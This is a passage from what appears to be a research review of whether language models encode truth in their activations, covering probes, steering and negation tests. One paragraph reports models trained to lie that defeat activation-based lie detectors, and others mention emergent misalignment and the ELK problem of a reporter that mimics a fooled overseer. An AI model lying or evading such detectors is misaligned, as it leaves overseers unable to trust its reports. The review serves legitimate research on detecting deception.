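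So the activations contained information that simple questions to the model did not bring out. The probe might still have found only a better measure of how probable a sentence is, because true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark designed their experiments to address this objection. Among negated sentences, the true ones tend to be less probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country a model rates most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. For the largest model in their study, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words and −0.89 for the negations of those statements.

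They also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts, to tell whether each ended in the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the statements about Spanish words, but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverged. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words in the two larger models. Arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary seem to share nothing except truth that would let a probe do this.

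The transfer was weaker in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so the separation mainly reflected something other than truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models develop more abstract features. However, they studied only one family of models, and because they used only simple statements that nobody disputes, they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

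### Why training could produce the signal

Training a model to predict text might produce such a signal because tracking whether a statement is true helps the model predict what comes next. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, a writer who has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, while one who has stated that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

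*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a language model could come to represent truth. The researchers trained a single-layer language model on artificial text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a line in its activations, and its loss on later tokens fell. They also found support for this account in ordinary pretrained models.

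This is a reply to the argument that representing truth would not help a system rewarded only for likely text. A web page that says Australia's capital is Sydney is more likely than most to get the population wrong too, and a model that detects the first error can predict the second. But the toy model compared each statement with what it had memorised from its training text, so it would presumably have classified a mistake that nearly every writer made as true.

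### Changing the activations

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model might store information about a statement's truth. They gave it a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run where the city was Toronto, which makes the statement true. As expected, replacing activations over the city's name or just before the answer made the model more likely to answer TRUE. Replacing activations over the end of the statement and its full stop had the same effect. The model could have combined the city and the country there to represent whether the whole statement was true.

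They then added a truth direction to the activations at that place when the statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true. They tested this on statements about Spanish words, using directions derived from other material. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones.

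| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages had a far larger effect than logistic regression, although the two methods classified these statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction. The bottom row weakens the claim that the effect comes from truth, because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text also changed many of the verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability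 almost coincide for statements about Spanish words. Running the same experiment on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge, would have been a harder test.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied activation steering to answers that models wrote in their own words. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for example about whether medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. Each attention layer contains several components called heads that work in parallel, and the researchers trained a separate probe on every head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3 per cent of the time. They selected the 48 heads with the best probes. While the model wrote its answer, they added to each selected head's output, at every token, the vector

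$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where θ is that head's truth direction, σ (here not the sigmoid) is the usual spread of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength.

Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent for Alpaca and from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent for Vicuna, both versions of Llama trained to follow instructions. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so Li and colleagues also reported a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. This score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca but only from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent for Vicuna, so some of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers. Stronger steering produced more refusals to comment. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on the direction used.

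Since the questions target misconceptions, these results are some evidence that the direction follows facts and not only popular opinion. The evidence is weaker because the direction was derived from TruthfulQA's own labelled answers, so it may partly reflect the cautious, debunking tone of the answers that score well there. Li and colleagues also tried the same directions, unchanged, on three other sets of questions. The share of questions on which the base model preferred the correct answer rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on real Google queries, from 89.6 to 91.1 on trivia and from 35.7 to 40.2 on a broad exam-style test. Some of the improvement carried over, but much less than one would expect from the TruthfulQA scores alone.

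### When the output is wrong and the activations are right

In the example of the postcard from Sydney, a signal of truth should keep favouring "Canberra" while the model writes "Sydney". Burns and colleagues ran a similar test by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to encourage the model to answer that wrongly too. This had little effect on most of their models, but the share of correct answers from one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

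Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked how much more a model encodes than it puts into its answers. They take a question and pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one. A model's knowledge of the fact, by their definition, is the share of pairs in which some score ranks the correct answer higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

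The score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" nearly zero, and its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Another method asked the model whether each candidate was correct and used the probability of the reply "True", which ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge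 because their definition considers only the ranking. The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cut-off of one half would have rejected every candidate.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *K* was higher with the probe than with the best external score for every model and every kind of question, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

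Gekhman and colleagues make a good criticism of earlier probes. A model may carry a signal of unfamiliarity when it reads about an obscure person, and a probe could use this to reject most statements about that person without detecting which are true. Ranking different answers to the same question largely removes the problem, because every answer concerns the same person. However, their comparison is slightly uneven. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores involved no such training. Part of the probe's advantage could come from having learned what sort of name counts as a manufacturer. This explanation is less convincing for answers the model never produced, since most of the wrong candidates were presumably also names of the right sort.

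A model's output can also fail after the model has, in some sense, reached the right verdict. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a proposed answer, then asked either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They built a linear readout from the difference of averages under the first wording. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.815 with the ordinary question but only 0.650 with the negated one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

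To find what had gone wrong, they took the same question and answer under two different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. As the content is identical, the difference must come from the instruction. Across many inputs, these differences lay mostly along a small number of directions, typically about eight, which they call the expression subspace. If *E* is a matrix with these directions as its columns, the corrected readout is

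$$w' = (I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

This removes the part of *w* that lies in the expression subspace. The corrected readout reached 0.802 on the negated question, close to the 0.805 reached by a readout fitted directly on that question. Jang and colleagues had used negated questions from other tasks to find the subspace, but not the negated correctness question. At half the model's depth, the original readout worked equally well under both wordings. It did worse on the negated question only in later layers, which suggests that the model had assessed the answer before the required form of reply interfered.

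The "label-free" in the title describes only the expression subspace. The readout still used benchmark labels in the main experiments. In a further test, the researchers fitted the readout to each model's own yes-or-no verdicts instead. In cases where a model's verdict under the negated question contradicted its verdict under the ordinary one, the corrected readout still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This is evidence of a stable internal assessment, but the assessment may be wrong, so the result bears more directly on honesty than on truth. When models judged whether a response was safe, the same correction raised the AUROC under negation from 0.480 to 0.891.

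Jang and colleagues confirmed that the readout direction affects the output. Adding it to the activations pushed models towards the verdict "correct" in all fourteen of their main combinations of model and dataset, while random directions did almost nothing. They also found that a readout taken before the model was asked for a judgment reached 0.741, compared with 0.812 afterwards. Some of the signal apparently arises because the model has been asked, so it may be weaker when the model is writing a letter or telling a story.

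### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, took a broader approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, begins by comparing language models with the brain, where most processing goes unnoticed and people can describe and reason with only some of it. The researchers looked for activations in Claude that play a similar role to this second kind of processing.

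Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. It does this by calculating how a small change to an activation would affect that token's probability, now or later in the text, and averaging the effect over a thousand prompts. When applied to a particular activation, the lens lists words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never does.

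When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" appeared, though the sentence had nothing to do with fruit. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones.

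These results support the idea that a model can represent a result internally without expressing it, and that this representation can determine a later answer. They do not show that the model represents the result as true. "Orange" appears because somebody asked for citrus fruits, and the model need not represent any statement about oranges as true. The experiments on sports, fruit and sums also do not identify a truth direction, because none of them compares true statements with false ones.

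Two other observations come closer to a signal of truth. The lens picked up the model's recognition of a bug in code it was reading, which is an unspoken assessment that something is wrong. It also showed the word "fictional" when the model was playing a character other than Claude. A model that registers "fictional" while writing the postcard from Sydney is keeping track of the pretence, but that label applies to the whole postcard, including any true sentences in it.

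A model might constantly use the difference between true and false statements without "true" or "false" appearing in the lens, so the absence of such words wouldn't count against a truth signal. In a similar case, the researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude continued it correctly without "adjective" appearing in the lens, and the word appeared only when they asked Claude to name the part of speech.

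### From decodable truth to belief

The most modest conclusion from this research is that probes can decode the truth of simple statements from a model's activations. The evidence is strong, and researchers now use such probes routinely. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, applies Azaria and Mitchell's method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score. The probes do not always work on new kinds of sentence or task, which limits what they can decode but does not undermine the basic finding.

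Marks and Tegmark go further and conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements along a line. *Truth is Universal* (2024) likewise calls earlier work with linear probes compelling evidence of "an internal, linear representation of truthfulness". In this report, a representation must be something the model uses, and the steering experiments give good reason to think that models use these directions. It is less clear from the experiments whether what the models use is truth, because the direction for likely text also has an effect.

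Others describe the results in terms of knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model an internal picture of real-world truths even when its output contradicts them, and Gekhman and colleagues say that a model can know an answer perfectly and still never produce it. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper claims that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". This goes much further than their main experiment, in which the model read sentences other people had written and had no occasion to lie. In the paper itself, they usually put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks.

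The strongest claim is that models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues, who need a notion of belief for their honesty benchmark, accept that this is debated but argue that models form internal representations of the world that could be a source of beliefs "in a meaningful sense". They cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which keeps an internal record of the board, and Llama 2 models whose activations reflect where places are and the order of events. They also cite evidence that a model that has stored the Eiffel Tower's location uses it consistently across prompts. In their own tests, larger models answered related questions consistently more often than smaller ones.

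This argument does not depend on a truth direction. The Othello model's record of the board represents the piece on each occupied square, but it need not include anything that marks the record as true, just as a map of Australia can be accurate without the word "true" printed on it. On this view, a model could have beliefs about the world without representing whether sentences are true. It could also have a truth direction but answer the same question so differently from one prompt to the next that Ren and colleagues would not say it has a belief.

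## Whether the internal signal is truth or something that goes with it

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. In most test sets, the true statements are also familiar, widely believed and marked as true by whoever labelled the data. To find out which of these properties the probe detects, researchers need statements that have some of them but not others. They started by adding the word "not" to existing statements, the simplest way to make new ones.

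### Probes that failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. As in the original study, the probes did fairly well on topics left out of the probes' training data. But the datasets contained very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right roughly 50 per cent of the time.

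| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

For the "extra training" columns, they trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the plain versions of the test statements, and on labelled negations from the other topic. Accuracy still didn't get above 63 per cent.

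A probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 50 per cent. A score of 37 per cent suggests that the probe was using a feature that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". It might, for example, have measured how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together, and so would accept both sentences about the earth. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that matches truth in plain statements but not in slightly different ones.

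### A second dimension

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure while keeping the idea that models represent truth. They proposed that truth occupies two dimensions of the activations. The first separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The second also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when the statements are negated.

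Suppose activations had only these two entries. A probe built from the difference of averages then gives the following scores, where a positive score means "true":

| Statement | Activation | Score, probe from plain statements | Score, probe from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
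| Sydney is not the capital of Australia (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

For the two plain statements, the difference of averages is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). Its dot product with the true negation's activation is 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The false negation also gives 0, so this probe cannot distinguish the two. With all four statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). The second dimension cancels out, and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

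The classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. The picture may also help explain why extra training helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. For the test on scientific facts, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 plain ones. With that mixture, the difference of averages in the example would be about (2, 1.87). Plain truths would score 3.87, but negated truths would score only 0.13, which has the right sign but would be lost in any noise. Their probes were small neural networks, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what went wrong.

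### Layers, instructions and harder statements

The example gives both dimensions equal weight. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that the weights change from layer to layer. They give the most detail for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general truth direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more of the variation than the other, whose share was falling.

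Variation is proportional to the square of distance, so at layer 7 the second number in the example should be about twice the first. The plain statements then lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and a probe built from them points along (2, 4). The true negation, now at (1, −2), scores 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one scores 6, so the probe gets every negation wrong. Poulis and colleagues observed this in layers 4 to 10, where probes that ranked plain statements about cities almost perfectly had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, meaning they ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements handled negations well.

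A direction that ignores negation emerges, but in later layers than one that depends on the wording. This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers. It might also matter that they used an older model, used a different kind of probe, or read the activation at the word before the full stop instead of at the full stop.

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder in steps. The last column below gives the share of the total variation in layer 25 activations that lies along each task's truth direction.

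| Task | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 1.1% |
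| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, followed by six cities | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A probe can work well even when the share is small, and probes still did on single arithmetic operations, but they got worse with each added operation. A probe trained on expressions with two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5) on expressions with three.

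Probes trained on single facts also worked on negations and pairs of facts, but they failed on statements that required counting how many cities in a list of three or more were in a given country. With two cities, a model only needs to check whether both are in the country. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations did carry information about whether those statements were true, but in a different direction from the ones the other probes had learned.

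The pattern held in all four models, but the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves. If a small model cannot work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the time it reaches the full stop, a probe may fail because the model could not do the arithmetic and so has no judgement of the statement's truth to detect. This explanation fits the five-city lists less well, because a dedicated probe did find a signal there. Length is another possible explanation, because the harder statements are also longer. The study included no models that reason step by step before answering, which can write down intermediate results and then only have to read them.

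The direction also depended on what the model was about to do. In one condition, the model only read a statement. In another, the statement came between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three simplest tasks, the truth directions from these two conditions were almost at right angles. Rewording the request for a verdict gave directions close to that of the original request. A nonsense sentence such as "Green table running bright" in place of the question shifted the direction less than the real question did, and the question without "Answer:" hardly shifted it.

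Some probes also generalized better when the model was asked to judge the statements. In Llama, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic did poorly on simple facts when the model only read them, but reached 0.96 when the model had to judge them. The request may make the model complete an assessment it otherwise leaves unfinished, or the probe may have switched to reading the word the model is about to produce, "yes" or "no". The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be encouraging for anyone who wants to detect an assessment that the model doesn't output.

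### When a model plays Darwin

The postcard from Sydney raised the question of whether a signal of truth would persist while the model writes something false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a similar question in models playing historical characters. They used ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Each character had 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All the statements are false today, so truth cannot explain a difference between the two sets.

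The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B into character in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuned it on 300 answers in character, or applied Open Character Training. Open Character Training trains a model on a written account of the character's voice and outlook, then on descriptions of itself in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material such as bad medical advice causes much broader misbehaviour.

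They measured the effect with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also made each model assert a false claim and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
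|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The statements in the bottom row differ from those in the other rows. Its probe score is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider mixture, so only large differences between the rows are informative. The fine-tuned model passed as its character in 98 per cent of identity checks, but the probe scores for the character's false beliefs barely changed. When challenged, the model often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

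This is evidence against the probe measuring only how likely a sentence is in its context. A sentence about the aether is much more likely from Darwin than from a modern assistant, so its score would have risen sharply if the probe measured only likelihood. Scores were also related to behaviour. Among the fine-tuned characters, the model defended about 7 per cent of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those scoring one standard deviation above.

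But taking on a role lowered the probes' scores for every kind of statement, and least for the false statements the character believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between these and the other false statements a protection gap. Llama's gap, in the probe's own units, was 0.88 with the right character's biography in the prompt, 0.67 with snippets from other characters' biographies, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopaedia facts. Most of the effect in Llama therefore didn't depend on which character it was playing. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

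Another problem with the Llama comparison is that it comes from layer 30. The researchers report that their probe, trained on plain text, could not tell true from false at layers 24 to 30 when the statements appeared in a chat. It worked well at layer 56, which they used for most of their main results.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and that outdated beliefs are plausible-sounding falsehoods, unlike the plain errors in the training data. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so their score was about 0.38 before the model played any character. That is high for false statements, and roughly what one would expect if the signal partly followed how many people have asserted something. However, the study also found that the direction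 separating beliefs a character would endorse from those the character would reject was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

Training can disturb the signal much more than acting does. *Did You Lie?*, a study described on the forum LessWrong, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that the researchers had trained to lie. The models' written reasoning was evidence that they believed something different from what they stated. Detectors that read activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but all of them did much worse on the models trained to lie. If those models still held the true belief, a probe for truth should still have found it.

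### Likelihood, coherence, opinion and the labeller

Of the rival explanations, likelihood has the most evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, where the true ones tend to be less probable, count against it, and so do the role-play results. Likelihood could still be part of the explanation, because Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also changed many of the model's true-or-false judgments.

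A signal of coherence would track whether a statement fits with what came before it and with what the model learned in training. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model computed something like this. Schouten and colleagues (2025), cited by Poulis and colleagues, show that placing a premise before a statement can change a probe's output for that statement. A signal of truth could change in the same way, just as a person who has read that Australia is moving its capital will change her mind about where the capital is. Sensitivity to context counts against the view that the signal represents truth only when the context is no evidence either way, or when the information available to the model gives good reason to distrust the context.

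Common opinion is harder to exclude, because researchers can only use statements whose truth value they are sure of, and most informed people agree about those. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the usual datasets as well as truth does, including being "true and commonly believed", being easy to verify online and being accepted by the scientific community. The role-play experiment does not separate truth from opinion either, because it compares what people believed in each character's time with present-day consensus, which it treats as the truth.

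The remaining alternative is that the internal signal tracks what a human labeller would say rather than what is true. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system's internal state may well represent the theft, since the system has to predict the effects of the thief's actions, but the owners see only the photograph. They therefore train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. Its training examples are cases where the owners are confident of the answer.

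Two different reporters would do equally well in this training: one that reports what the system's state indicates about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person looking at the screen would conclude. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and in those cases the owners would write the wrong label.

A truth probe is a reporter of this kind. Language models learn to predict human writing, so they very probably have some internal state that corresponds to what an informed person would say. A probe that found this state would match every label, correct or incorrect, so it could do better on a flawed dataset than a probe that had found truth. For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contains the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not clearly true.

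Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by using no labels, and relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let the probe give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions one, and do the reverse for all other questions:

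$$p(x^+) = f(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - f(q), \qquad f(q) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here *f(q)* is 1 if question *q* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss in Contrast-Consistent Search are zero. This probe therefore scores as well on that loss as one that detects truth.

A linear probe can find only properties that the activations encode linearly, and it will tend to find the most prominent one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's datasets, that was whether a sentence contained a negation. Their probes, trained without labels, repeatedly gave one score to every sentence with "not" and the opposite score to every sentence without it, although Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this. Agreement with what most people would say is also a consistent property, and probably a prominent one in a system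 trained on what people say.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that no single test will rule out all these alternatives. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion can be met in part, and meeting only one is not enough.

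*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer this standard to asking whether the beliefs are reasonable given the training text, which might seem fairer because a model could learn from misleading sources. They argue that it is very hard to say which false things a system ought to believe after training on much of the internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs explain this better. The evidence for accuracy is strong on simple, settled facts. But it does little to rule out rival explanations of the signal, because researchers cannot test a probe's accuracy on claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where the truth might differ from people's opinions.

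*Coherence* requires a probe's readings to stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning, to reverse when it is negated, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The early probes failed this test badly. Later ones pass it for negation and simple conjunctions if the researcher chooses the layer and the training statements well. I think the evidence is fair, but a signal that only goes with truth can also easily be coherent, as the label-free probes showed.

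*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading truth to work in every domain. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses between subjects as two different codes, so the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model would fail. Some evidence for uniformity is impressive. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on single arithmetic operations reached 0.96 on statements about cities. But their probes failed on counting, and the direction changed when they asked the model for a verdict. They also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single task transferred poorly and those trained on more than forty datasets did better. The larger mixture might reveal one shared direction, or it might just teach the probe many local ones. The evidence for uniformity is weaker than the evidence for the other three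 criteria.

*Use* requires the representation to guide what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A relative can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests his own money according to the tips. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into correct verdicts that play no part in the model's answers.

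Steering experiments address this directly, but many assume that the direction that best reveals truth is also the one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the assumption in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a continuous range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

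The matrix Σ_W measures how much the activations vary among true statements and among false ones, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the formula gives the plain difference of averages. As λ gets smaller, the direction tilts away from whatever else varies in the activations. To compare all the directions at equal side effects, the researchers had each one change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount.

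On TruthfulQA, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. Steering with a direction from the part of the range where these probes lay changed the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference of averages. The best steering directions lay much closer to the difference of averages, which was a worse probe. The researchers found a similar separation between the best probes and the best steering directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they checked, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts.

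Weak steering along an accurate probe's direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. Tilting a direction away from other variation, such as city size, makes it a better probe but can make it worse for steering. Sadeghi and Becker show that, in an idealised case, the probing direction and the steering direction are different descriptions of the same feature. They also found that they could predict fairly well where steering would work best by counting only the part of each push that lies along the difference of averages.

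The size of the gap is less certain. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction so that probing and steering used the same text, Gemma's probing direction steered 30 per cent more strongly than the difference of averages, although a direction further along the range still did best. They measured the model's preference between answers, not which answer it gave, and tested truthfulness on only one dataset. These and the earlier steering results are good evidence that models use something along these directions. It is uncertain whether they use it as a guide to truth or to something that usually accompanies it.

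### What would settle the dispute

Each existing experiment separates truth from one or two of the properties that tend to go with it. A decisive experiment would need a false statement that is more likely as text than the true one, more widely believed, and labelled true, as well as a model whose training data nonetheless contains enough evidence to reach the true one. This is hard to arrange with web text, because nobody knows exactly what a model was trained on, but it is feasible with a model trained on text about a simulated world.

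Suppose the simulation contains two mountains, and the northern one is higher. Nine out of ten articles in the training text call the southern one the highest peak in the country. The training text also includes survey tables with angles and distances from which the heights can be calculated, and these tables are reliable about every other mountain. Labellers who read the articles would mark "The southern mountain is the highest" as true. Researchers would train a probe only on statements about undisputed subjects, then apply it unchanged to statements about the two peaks. They would also have to confirm that the model can work out the right answer from the tables when asked, because otherwise the model would have no true belief for the probe to detect.

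If the probe then favoured the northern mountain, it could not be tracking likelihood, opinion or the labeller's verdict. The researchers would next push the activations along the probe's direction and along the difference of averages, to see whether the model changed its advice to a climber who wants to reach the country's highest point. If that advice changed, and so did the model's answers in other tasks that depend on the heights, this would show that the model uses the signal. The signal might still mark coherence with the survey tables, but following reliable measurements against the prevailing account is about as close to truth as any system can get without measuring the mountains itself.

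If the probe favoured the southern mountain even though the model could calculate the right answer, the probe would be detecting something other than truth in that model, most likely what people say. The result might also depend on training. Running the experiment before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would show whether rewarding a model for being right shifts the probe's result from the articles' answer towards the survey's.

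## Whether a model's confidence can stand in for truth

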